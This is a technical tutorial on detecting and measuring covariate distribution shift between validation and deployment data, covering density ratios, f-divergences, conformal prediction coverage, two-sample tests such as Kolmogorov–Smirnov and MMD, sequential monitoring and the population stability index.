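# Comparing new covariates with validation data to measure distribution shift

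## The task, its origin and the ideas it needs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model was checked on and the data it receives in use. Developers usually check a model on a validation set, which consists of cases with known outcomes that they kept out of training. The results, such as an error rate or a margin of error, describe cases like those in the validation set. A hospital that installs the model may have different patients, and so may the hospital that supplied the validation data three years later.

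The new cases mostly arrive without their outcomes. If a model predicts whether a tumour will return within five years, nobody can check today's predictions for five years. But the hospital already has the covariates, the inputs the model uses to make its predictions, such as age, blood values and the pixels of a scan. Let X be the covariates and Y the outcome, P the distribution of the validation cases, and Q the distribution of the new cases, the deployment data. The user has pairs (X, Y) from P but only X from Q, and has to decide how far to trust the validation result on Q.

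Comparing the two sets of covariates helps with parts of that decision. It can show that something has changed and roughly by how much, and it can guide a correction or at least a wider margin of error. How much it helps depends on the kind of change.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

The joint distribution of X and Y has two parts: how often each value of X occurs, and how Y is distributed at a given X. Covariate shift changes only the first part, while conditional shift changes the second. Clinical researchers call covariate shift "case-mix shift". *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) lists some ordinary causes: patients age, a new clinic brings in people with different demographics, or someone applies a model for adults to children.

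A single example can show both kinds. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, consider a model that estimates the volume Y of a tumour from features X of a CT image. The image depends on the tumour and on the dose M of contrast agent the patient received. In their toy version, X is Y + M plus noise. Suppose the researchers who assembled the data discarded poor-quality images. They selected on X alone, so the result is covariate shift, in which the hospital's images differ from theirs on the whole but any particular image still goes with the same range of tumour volumes.

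Suppose instead that patients given a low dose of contrast agent rarely entered the collection. At a given brightness, the agent then contributes more to the brightness, and the tumour less, in the research images than in the hospital's. The relation of Y to X therefore differs at the hospital, which is called conditional shift, and a model built and checked on the research images will tend to underestimate tumours there.

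The distribution of X changes in both stories, so someone who compared only the images would notice a shift each time but could not tell which kind it was. The distinction also depends on what counts as a covariate. If the hospital records the dose and the model uses it, selection by dose becomes selection on a covariate, and the second story becomes a case of covariate shift. Most methods for comparing covariates assume covariate shift, and justifying that assumption requires knowing how the data came about.

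### Density ratios and divergences

Let p and q be the densities of the covariates under P and Q. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the number of times more likely the value x is among the new cases than among the validation cases. Its usefulness comes from an identity that holds for any function h of the covariates with a finite average under Q:

E_P[w(X)h(X)] = ∫ (q(x)/p(x)) h(x) p(x) dx = ∫ h(x) q(x) dx = E_Q[h(X)].

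The identity means that an average over the new cases equals an average over the validation cases weighted by w. Setting h equal to 1 everywhere shows that w averages 1 under P. Under covariate shift, the identity also holds for functions of X and Y together, because their average at each x is the same under both distributions. Labelled validation cases can therefore stand in for new cases without labels.

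The one condition is that p must be positive wherever q is. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. Weighting such a dataset cannot make it represent a general population that includes women.

In this invented example, the only covariate is a patient's age band. The last column gives the share of patients whose true outcome falls within a 90% margin of error.

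| Age band | Share under P | Share under Q | Density ratio | Coverage in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 40% | 1 | 95% |
| 50 to 70 | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 90% |
| Over 70 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 80% |

Coverage averages 90% over the validation patients and 88% over the new patients. The weighted average over the validation patients is also 88% (0.4 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.80 = 0.88).

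To state the size of a shift in one number, statisticians use an f-divergence. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it over the density ratio:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w(X))].

If P and Q agree, w is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative, because f is convex and w averages 1 under P. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w(X) over the new cases. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of w under P, so a few very large ratios can increase it sharply. For the age bands, the KL divergence is 0.14 (with natural logarithms) and the chi-squared divergence is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3.

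Merging the two older bands reduces both numbers to zero, because patients over 50 make up 60% of each population. The coarser description hides the shift. More generally, replacing X by any function T(X) can never increase an f-divergence. This result, the data processing inequality, follows because the density ratio of T at a value t is the average of w(X) over the validation cases with T(X) = t, and a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the convex function. Averaging over t gives the inequality.

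A shift measured on a projection of the covariates, meaning a map from many covariates to one or a few numbers, is a lower bound on the shift in the covariates themselves. Under covariate shift, the distribution of Y given X stays the same, so the density ratio of the pair (X, Y) is just w(x) and the pair has shifted exactly as far as X has. Any measure of the model's error is a function of the pair, so the divergence between the error distributions can be at most the divergence between the covariate distributions, though a large change in the covariates may do no harm.

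### Prediction sets and their coverage

The margin of error in the table was left vague on purpose. The usual way to build one with a guarantee is split conformal prediction, which belongs to a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s on. In place of a single prediction it gives a prediction set, a collection of plausible outcomes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure. With n validation cases and a target coverage of 1 − α it runs as follows:

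1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when outcome y fits badly with the model's prediction at x. For a numerical outcome the common choice is the absolute error, |y − prediction at x|.
2. Compute the score of every validation case, using its true outcome.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it the threshold.
4. For a new case with covariates x, return every outcome y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold. With absolute errors this is an interval around the prediction.

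The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the validation cases. Exchangeable means that shuffling all n + 1 cases would leave their joint distribution unchanged, which is true of independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee requires no assumption about the model, though a terrible model produces large sets.

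This holds because, if the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list of all n + 1 scores (leaving ties aside). The new outcome falls in the prediction set exactly when its score is among the smallest k, where k is the position from step 3, and this has probability k/(n + 1). Pournaderi (2026) stresses in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that this probability is an average over the validation samples one might have drawn. Any one sample gives a threshold that is a little too high or too low.

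If X shifts, the argument breaks at its first step. A new case from Q is more likely to land in some regions of the covariates than a validation case was, and where the model does badly in those regions, the new score tends towards the top of the list. The change-of-measure identity gives the exact size of the damage. Hold the threshold fixed and let c(x) be the local coverage, the probability that the set contains the outcome at covariate value x. Under covariate shift c is the same function for old and new cases, and

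coverage under Q = E_P[w(X)c(X)] = coverage under P + Cov_P(w(X), c(X)).

So coverage falls if the new cases concentrate where local coverage is low, as with the patients over 70, and rises if they concentrate where local coverage is high. If c is constant, coverage stays the same however large the shift is.

Experiments show that covariate shift can lower or raise coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA airfoils, with five covariates, and built 90% intervals around a linear regression. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the intervals covered 90.2% of ordinary test cases on average. When the researchers resampled the test cases to favour low values of one covariate and high values of another, average coverage fell to 82.2%. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the spread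 of the outcome grew with the covariate, and the new cases had smaller covariate values than the validation cases. Coverage rose from 90% to 94.6%, but the intervals were about 18% wider than the new cases required.

Even without knowing c(x), we can put a crude limit on the change in coverage. Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that coverage can change by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the f-divergence with f(t) = |t − 1|/2. For the age bands that distance is 0.2, so coverage could not drop below 70%, and the true drop was two points. Correia and Louizos also consider the distance impractical to estimate without access to the two densities.

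### Robustness sets

One response to a shift is to correct for it by weighting the validation scores with the density ratio w, as Tibshirani and colleagues do. If w is known, this restores the guarantee exactly, but in practice w has to be estimated. The other response is to treat Q as uncertain and ask for a guarantee that holds for every distribution in some collection, called the robustness set. (*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) uses the term "uncertainty set", which is standard in robust optimisation.) The most common form is a ball around P, which contains all distributions Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, where the radius ρ is the largest divergence the user wants to allow.

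The kinds of shift the set allows matter as much as its radius. In the age-band example, with the chi-squared divergence and ρ = 0.3, if only the age mix may change, the worst mix in the set has 20% of patients under 50, 40% between 50 and 70, and 40% over 70, and coverage is 87%. The actual new population, which also lies at distance 0.3, has 88% coverage. But if the set contains every joint distribution of X and Y within the same radius, the worst-case distribution can put more weight directly on the patients whose outcomes the intervals miss, whatever their age, and coverage can fall to about 74%. Protecting against conditional shift therefore makes every prediction set larger, because the user has to raise the threshold to bring worst-case coverage back up to 90%.

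Other designs fall in between. Subbaswamy and colleagues let the user name the variables whose distribution may change and hold others fixed, so that a hospital can ask what happens if doctors order a test less often for the same patients. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, correct for the covariate shift by weighting and put a ball only around the distribution of Y given X. Each design still requires someone to choose how large a change to allow.

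### Where the question comes from

The central idea of this subject addresses the problem of choosing a radius. In August 2020 Maxime Cauchois, Suyash Gupta, Alnur Ali and John Duchi released *Robust Validation*, which gives prediction sets with nearly the right coverage for every distribution in an f-divergence ball. The journal version appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). Their method sets the radius by searching the validation data for regions of the covariates where coverage is poor. It does not use the new cases, even when many are available.

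In the closing discussion, the four authors call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring of their open questions, and suggest comparing the new covariates with the validation covariates as another way to settle it. They mention the weighting of Tibshirani and colleagues as one route but doubt it, because estimating density ratios may sometimes be feasible but is "likely impossible in high-dimensional scenarios". With hundreds of covariates, even a large sample is spread thinly over the space on which w is defined. Their own suggestion, made in a single sentence, is that one could use projections of the data "to match X-statistics on new test data" and generate the robustness set from the match.

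Summary statistics, such as the mean of a covariate or of a projection, are appealing because they are averages. A few thousand cases are enough to estimate an average well in any number of dimensions, without estimating w at every point.

The sentence does not specify, though, which projections to use or how matching them produces a robustness set. On one reading, the user reweights the validation cases until their statistics agree with those of the new cases, and takes the resulting divergence as the radius. On another, the set consists of all distributions whose statistics agree with the new ones, perhaps with a limit on their distance from P. The radius in the first reading may be too small. By the data processing inequality, a shift measured through projections is a lower bound on the true shift, but the radius must be an upper bound if Q is to lie inside the ball. In the second reading,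 the set contains Q by construction, up to sampling error and any limit on distance. However, many other distributions also match a handful of averages, and the model may perform far worse on some of them than on Q. Neither reading addresses conditional shift.

### A running example

The calculations that follow use one numerical example. A model has 5,000 labelled validation cases, and its prediction sets should cover 90% of outcomes. The threshold is therefore the 4,501st smallest validation score (0.9 × 5,001, rounded up). If nothing shifts, coverage averages 90.0% across possible validation samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so much smaller discrepancies are not worth investigating.

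There is a single covariate, standardised so that it follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, in the validation data. In deployment it follows N(0.5, 1): the new cases sit half a standard deviation higher, with the same spread. Dividing one normal density by the other gives

w(x) = exp(x/2 − 1/8).

The ratio is 0.32 at x = −2, 1 at x = 0.25 and 2.40 at x = 2. Statisticians call a change of this form an exponential tilt, and Tibshirani and colleagues applied one to two of the five covariates in their airfoil data. The two bell curves appear to overlap almost everywhere, but the difference is clearer in the tail. About 2.3% of validation cases, or 114 of the 5,000, lie above x = 2, compared with 6.7% of the new cases.

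The example does not specify the outcome. The two normal distributions determine the density ratio and every divergence between the covariate distributions, but the change in coverage also depends on how local coverage varies with x. A user would have to estimate that relationship from the 5,000 labelled cases, and could apply it to the new cases only if the distribution of Y given X had stayed the same.

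## Testing whether the new covariates differ from the validation covariates

A two-sample test checks whether the validation covariates and the new covariates could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The user computes a statistic that tends to be large when the distributions differ, and then a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the distributions were the same. A common rule is to report a shift when the p-value is below 5%, so when the distributions are the same, the user will still report a shift in about one test in twenty.

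These tests apply to a batch of cases. Deciding whether a single case is unusual is a separate task, which *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls sample-level detection. Sample-level detection can miss a shift entirely, as in the age-band example, where every new patient belonged to a familiar age band and only the proportion of patients in each band had changed.

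### Choosing the reference sample

The user should compare the new cases with the validation set rather than the training set, because the validation result describes the validation cases and the user wants to know whether it carries over. Using the training set could also raise a false alarm because of overfitting. A model fits its training cases more closely than fresh cases from the same distribution, so its predictions tend to be more confident for the training cases than for new ones, even when nothing has shifted. The same problem can arise with any tool fitted to the training data, such as a method for compressing many columns into a few. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a software library for these tests, therefore recommends fitting such tools on one sample and comparing the new data with another. Evidently AI, which teaches a course on monitoring models, advises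 using training data as the reference only if nothing else is available.

How the developers chose the validation cases also matters. A random split spreads every month's cases evenly over the training and validation sets, so the two have the same distribution however much the data drifted during collection. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) showed this in *Failing Loudly* with viewing angle in place of time, using COIL-100, a collection of photographs that show 100 objects from all sides. When they shuffled the photographs before splitting them, their tests correctly found no shift. When one sample held the angles from 0 to 175 degrees and the other held the rest, the tests found a clear shift.

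When data accumulate over years, developers can keep the most recent data for validation. Comparing these with the older training data shows, before deployment, how fast the covariates are changing. Covariates can change quickly. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted about a year of messages to OpenAI's chatbots into 12 consecutive periods and compared earlier periods with later ones. Their main measure, MAUVE, is a similarity score for collections of text that is near 1 when they match and near 0 when they have little in common. The average score was 0.54. A random split of the same messages would have mixed the periods and hidden the change.

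If a split by time leaves only winter cases in the validation data, every summer will look like a shift, which is why Evidently AI tells users to allow for seasonality. Someone with several years of data can use the same months of an earlier year as the reference, or compare past months with one another to learn how much they normally vary.

### Choosing what to compare

A user can test twenty columns of clinical data directly. An image has thousands of pixels and a text has no columns, so the user first needs a shorter representation. This can be the principal components (the few directions in which the data vary most), an embedding (a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or text), or the model's own outputs, such as the probabilities it assigns to each class. Any of these can give the same values to cases that differ, so the test can miss a shift. By the data processing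 inequality, a representation chosen in advance cannot create a shift where there is none.

In medical imaging, the shifts a test detects can depend on whether it compares the model's outputs or embeddings of the images. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) changed the mix of scanners in a set of mammograms. With 250 new exams, a test on the model's outputs detected 25% of these shifts. Tests on embeddings detected at least 80%, except when the embedding came from a network with random weights. In chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. But it did better than all the embedding tests when the researchers changed how common the disease was.

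The outputs of a model that assesses breast density should depend on the breast and as little as possible on the scanner, so switching scanners hardly changes them. Roschewitz and colleagues test both the outputs and the embeddings and combine the p-values. Tests on embeddings can also miss shifts, and which ones they miss depends on how the embedding network was trained. Seldon points out that, for text, a test on embeddings is strictly no longer a test of the input itself.

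### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The oldest of the three standard tests works on one covariate at a time. Let F_P(z) be the share of validation cases whose value is at most z, and F_Q(z) the same share among the new cases. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|.

With n validation cases and m new cases, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). The same threshold applies to every continuous covariate, whatever its distribution, because D depends only on the order of the pooled values.

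To apply the Bonferroni correction, the user tests each of the d covariates separately and reports a shift if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/d. Each test has at most a 0.05/d chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of these, 5%, however strongly the covariates are correlated.

Correcting for 100 tests only slightly more than doubles the number of cases needed. The largest gap in the running example is 0.197, and a single test reaches its threshold at that gap with about 95 cases in each sample. If the shifted covariate is one of 100 tested, the required number rises to about 213.

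Testing each covariate separately misses changes in how the covariates relate to each other. Suppose two standardised covariates are unrelated in the validation data but strongly correlated in deployment. Each covariate has the same distribution as before, so separate tests will not detect the change, however many cases there are.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the covariates together. It requires a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two cases are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)), which equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 when they are far apart relative to the width s. Let X and X′ be independent draws from P, and Z and Z′ independent draws from Q. Then

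MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(X, Z)].

The first two terms are the average similarity within each population, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are the same and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are equal, so a large enough sample can reveal any difference, including a change in correlation alone. The kernel maps each case to a point in an infinite-dimensional space, and the MMD is the distance between the average points of the two populations.

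To estimate it, the user averages the kernel over all pairs of cases, leaving out each case's pair with itself. The result has no natural scale. In the running example, MMD² is 0.047 with a kernel width of 1 and 0.020 with a width of 3, although the shift is the same. Many users set the width from the median distance between cases, and obtain the p-value from a permutation test:

1. Compute the estimate for the actual validation and new cases.
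2. Pool all the cases, shuffle them, divide them into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat the second step B times, for instance 1,000.
4. Count the shuffled estimates that are at least as large as the actual one, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

The ranking argument used for conformal prediction also justifies this test, because if P and Q are equal, the actual division of the covariates is just one more random division.

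Shuffling has to keep grouped data points together. In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, each mammography exam had four images, and they shuffled whole exams. Shuffling images individually would have treated related images as independent, which leads to too many false alarms.

### The classifier test

The third test trains a classifier to distinguish validation cases from new cases. The user labels every validation case 0 and every new case 1, splits each set in half, and trains the classifier on the first halves. The classifier then predicts the labels of the second halves. If P and Q are equal, the covariates carry no information about the label, so accuracy should be near 50% when the two sets are the same size. A binomial test shows whether the accuracy is higher than chance would explain. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) instead compares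 it with the accuracy obtained after shuffling the labels.

Another measure of the classifier's success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new case a higher score than a randomly chosen validation case, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect separation.

This test can detect any difference the classifier can learn. It also helps explain the alarm, because the user can inspect the new cases with the highest scores or check which columns the classifier relies on. But half the data goes into training. Every new batch also requires a new classifier, which is why Roschewitz and colleagues left the method out of their system.

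### The running example, and why significance is not size

In the running example, the gap between the two distribution functions is largest, at 0.197, when x = 0.25, halfway between the means of 0 and 0.5. There, 59.9% of validation cases and 40.1% of new cases lie below x. With 100 cases on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is 0.192, so the test can only just detect the shift. Sampling noise usually makes the observed maximum a little larger than the true gap, so the test will detect the shift more often than not. If the user compares the new cases with all 5,000 validation cases, about 48 new cases are enough to only just detect it.

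The best possible classifier labels every case above 0.25 as new. Its accuracy is 59.9% and its AUC is 0.64. With 100 validation cases and 100 new cases, training on half of each leaves 100 cases for the test, and the classifier must get at least 59 of them right for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Even a classifier that had learned the best rule exactly would get that many right only about three times in five.

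If the new mean is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the largest gap falls to 0.04 and the best AUC to 0.53, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still becomes significant at about 2,300 cases on each side. With 5,000 on each side, the test's threshold corresponds to a shift of 0.07 standard deviations. Such small shifts can do little harm. Because the two densities cross only once here, the largest gap equals the total variation distance, so by Correia and Louizos's bound, the shift of 0.1 can change coverage by at most four percentage points.

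A user can just as easily miss a real shift when there are few cases. With 50 cases on each side, the threshold is 0.27, and the test will often fail to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. A p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the number of cases, so the user needs to estimate the size separately.

### What *Failing Loudly* found

Rabanser and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these methods on high-dimensional data, and researchers still compare later work against it. They used two small-image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), with 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images in each. They fitted the representations on separate training images, altered the test images, and checked whether a test at the 5% level detected the change.

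The alterations included adding noise at three strengths, rotating, shifting and zooming images, removing images from one class, and applying adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to make a model misclassify an image. The researchers altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, repeated the experiments over five random splits, and ran the tests on between 10 and 10,000 new cases. They stopped at 1,000 for MMD because the computation it requires grows with the square of the sample size. The table shows the percentage of simulated shifts detected for several of the methods.

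| Representation | Test | 100 new cases | 1,000 new cases | 10,000 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| 32 principal components | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Untrained neural encoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Model's class probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28 | 55 | – |
| Untrained neural encoder | MMD | 43 | 61 | – |
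| Model's class probabilities | MMD | 35 | 50 | – |
| None (classifier trained on images) | Classifier test | 21 | 51 | 67 |

Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. The best method overall, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the ten class probabilities that the model already produces, also required the least computation. The classifier test did badly with few cases but caught up as the number of cases grew, as expected for a method that uses half its data for training.

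Averages like these depend heavily on which shifts the researchers simulated. The best method rarely detected the weakest noise (3% of the time with 100 cases and 10% with 10,000). It detected the removal of images from one class 7% of the time with 100 cases and 70% with 10,000. When only images of one class remained and the researchers also distorted some of them, 20 cases were always enough to detect the shift.

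The tests also detected a shift that the researchers had not introduced. The original training and test sets of MNIST are supposedly a random split, but people drew the digit 6 differently in each. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open. Comparing the two sets of sixes directly gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, but the researchers judged the difference harmless to the model.

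### What later studies changed

For some shifts, there are now better representations than the model's outputs. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) uses numbers from inside the network. For each image, it multiplies the weight of every connection in a layer by the activity of the unit the connection comes from. It averages the resulting numbers over the training images of each class, then computes the distance between a new image's numbers and each class average. With ten classes, this gives ten distances per image. *MAGDiff* applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction to these distances, just as Rabanser and colleagues do with the class probabilities.

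They compared the distances with the class probabilities on five image collections, using noise, blur and geometric distortion at six strengths. On average, the distances detected 40.7% of the shifts with 100 cases and 80.4% with 1,000, while the class probabilities detected 24.7% and 59.2%. The gap was largest for blur. When the researchers applied the strongest blur to half the MNIST images, the distances detected it 92% of the time with 100 cases, and the class probabilities 5%. But on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, distances from the last layer did slightly worse than class probabilities (44.9% against 46.2%), though an earlier layer reached 53.7%. The distances also brought no improvement when only the proportions of the classes changed.

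This agrees with the mammography results. Outputs are good at revealing changes in how common each class is, while changes in the images' appearance show up better in earlier layers or a separate embedding. Adversarial changes are an exception because they barely alter the pixels but are designed to change the outputs. In *Failing Loudly*, tests on the class probabilities detected 83% of adversarial shifts with 1,000 cases. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of that experiment, and its pixel-by-pixel Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected none of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10.

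Researchers have not yet agreed on which test is best. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes one comparison in which classifier tests consistently outperformed MMD and tests on outputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that the choice of test can drastically change the sensitivity. If a user has little idea what might shift, it seems sensible to run one test on the outputs and one on an embedding, and to correct for running two tests.

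Large samples are now less of an obstacle to MMD. Pullu and colleagues replaced the exact kernel with an approximation whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of cases, and applied it to a table of 137.5 million rows. They added an artificial outcome column, changed its relation to the covariates partway through, and tested the covariates and the outcome together. The covariates did not change, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method detects covariate shift. The approximate MMD flagged 80% of the affected stretches of data and 3% of the others when the change was strong, but none of the affected stretches when the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes.

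### Test prompts and real prompts

Developers of language models have the same problem, since they evaluate a model on a fixed set of test prompts and then release it to users who may write quite different ones. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, compared test prompts with users' prompts at Microsoft, where privacy rules kept the developers from reading what users wrote. A language model inside the protected system described each prompt along 21 dimensions, such as intent, formality, subject and length, and only these descriptions left the system.

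For each dimension, Levit and colleagues computed the distance between the test prompts and real prompts, then compared it with the average distance after randomly reassigning the test prompts' shares among the categories. The score is 1 if the two sets match and 0 if the test set is no closer than the random average. It measures similarity and gives no p-value. The hand-written test set for an assistant that creates Excel files had a weighted average score of 0.284 across the dimensions when compared with a week of real use in April 2026. A synthetic test set built to match the real proportions scored 0.917.

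The assistant also did worse on the matched set, with its average accuracy rating from a language model judge falling from 4.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old test set had overstated the assistant's performance. That is plausible, but a language model wrote the matched prompts, and they may differ from real ones in ways the 21 dimensions do not capture.

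Safety tests are further still from everyday use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two collections of harmful test requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one embedding, the average similarity was 0.19 among the test requests and 0.055 between test requests and real queries, and MMD also showed a separation. The two test collections were about as far from each other as from the real queries. This comparison is limited because the real queries came from ordinary users, while the designers of a safety test want to represent attackers. Kaur notes that no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

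### False alarms from identifier columns

Some columns differ between any two batches but have nothing to do with the outcome. AutoGluon's tutorial *Covariate Shift Analysis* runs a classifier test on the Titanic passenger list, which comes as separate training and test files. The classifier separates the files perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 and a p-value of 0.001. The tool flags two columns, PassengerId with an importance score of 0.476 and Name with 0.0002, so PassengerId explains nearly all of the separation. PassengerId is a running number, and the two files contain different ranges of it. When this column is dropped, the tool finds no substantial difference.

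The first result was statistically correct but useless, since the distribution of PassengerId does differ between the files. Dates, invoice numbers and file names can cause the same problem. A user should remove such columns before testing unless the model uses them, in which case the alarm may indicate a real fault in the model.

Identifier columns can also hide a real shift. At Trendyol, Pullu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction and detected a shift in every stretch of data, both before and after they introduced one. Two identifier columns, with about 5.9 million and 183,000 distinct values, produced a gap of about 0.20 throughout, while the change they wanted to find produced a gap of about 0.06. They suspect that their sampling also contributed, because they took the first 10,000 rows of a reference table and the first 20,000 rows of each stretch,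 which are not random samples. They have not yet separated the two causes, but a user can guard against both by removing the identifiers and drawing the two samples in the same way.

### Repeated testing

A monitoring system repeats the test every week or every day. At the 5% level, 52 weekly tests produce 2.6 false alarms a year on average if nothing shifts. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 93%. They are not quite independent, because they all use the same validation set. An unrepresentative validation sample can therefore make false alarms come in clusters.

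Adding each week's cases to the earlier ones and testing the growing sample still raises the chance of a false alarm, because each test gives random variation another opportunity to cross the threshold. For a simple test of a mean, ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level raise that chance to about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. Dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but the user has to know that number in advance, and each test becomes less sensitive.

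A sequential test keeps the total error below 5% however often the user looks. Jang and colleagues published a sequential version of the classifier test in 2022. The principle is easiest to see as a series of bets:

1. Start with a stake of 1. Pair each new case with a validation case that has not yet appeared in a pair.
2. Predict which of the two is the new one, using a rule based only on earlier pairs.
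3. Multiply the stake by 1 + λ if the prediction is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand.
4. Report a shift if the stake ever reaches 20.

If P and Q are equal, every prediction has an even chance of being right, so the expected stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative stake that starts at 1 and has no expected growth has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The 5% limit on false alarms therefore holds for the whole life of the monitoring system, even if the user checks the stake after every case.

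In the running example, the best rule predicts that the case with the higher x is the new one. It is right in 64% of pairs, and this proportion is the AUC. With λ at its best value of 0.28, the stake reaches 20 after about 80 pairs on average. With a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the best λ is much smaller and reaching 20 takes about 1,900 pairs. In practice, the user has to learn both the rule and the best λ during the test, which takes more pairs.

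The guarantee requires using each validation case in only one pair, so the 5,000 in the example last for 5,000 new cases. The new cases must also be independent of one another. Patients who arrive during the same flu outbreak are not, and Rabanser and colleagues left monitoring over time as an open question partly because neighbouring cases are often correlated. A sequential test can also raise alarms about ordinary variation. In the Trendyol data, all the tests jumped at one stretch where nobody had introduced a change, and the researchers traced the jump to daytime traffic patterns.

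## Measuring how large the covariate shift is

A test can detect a shift too small to matter, so the user also needs to measure the shift's size by estimating how far Q is from P.

### Standardised mean difference

The simplest measure is the mean of the new cases minus the mean of the validation cases, divided by the standard deviation among the validation cases. Some users divide by the pooled standard deviation of both samples instead. The result is in standard deviations, so a user can compare a change in age with a change in blood pressure. In the running example, the difference is 0.5.

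For a covariate that is "yes" for a share q of the validation data, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing the absolute change in each category's share by this standard deviation, then averaging over the categories. It suggests treating values above 0.1 as practically significant, a threshold based on simulated examples. If a bank's customers go from 50% to 50.5% men, the value is only 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, although a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 100,000 customers in each dataset gives a p-value of 0.15%.

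Even if nothing has shifted, the standardized mean difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of validation and new cases. The standard deviation is about 0.14 with 100 cases in each group and 0.02 with 5,000.

The standardised mean difference detects only changes in the mean. Suppose the new cases have the same mean as the validation cases, but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The standardised mean difference is zero, yet 12.4% of the new cases lie more than two units from the mean, compared with 4.6% of the validation cases. If the model does badly on extreme cases, coverage will fall. The user could also compare variances, but the distributions could still differ in other ways, so it helps to compare whole distributions.

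### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). The user divides a covariate into bins, often the ten tenths of the validation data, and finds the share of validation cases p_j and of new cases q_j in each bin. Then

PSI = Σ_j (q_j − p_j) ln(q_j/p_j).

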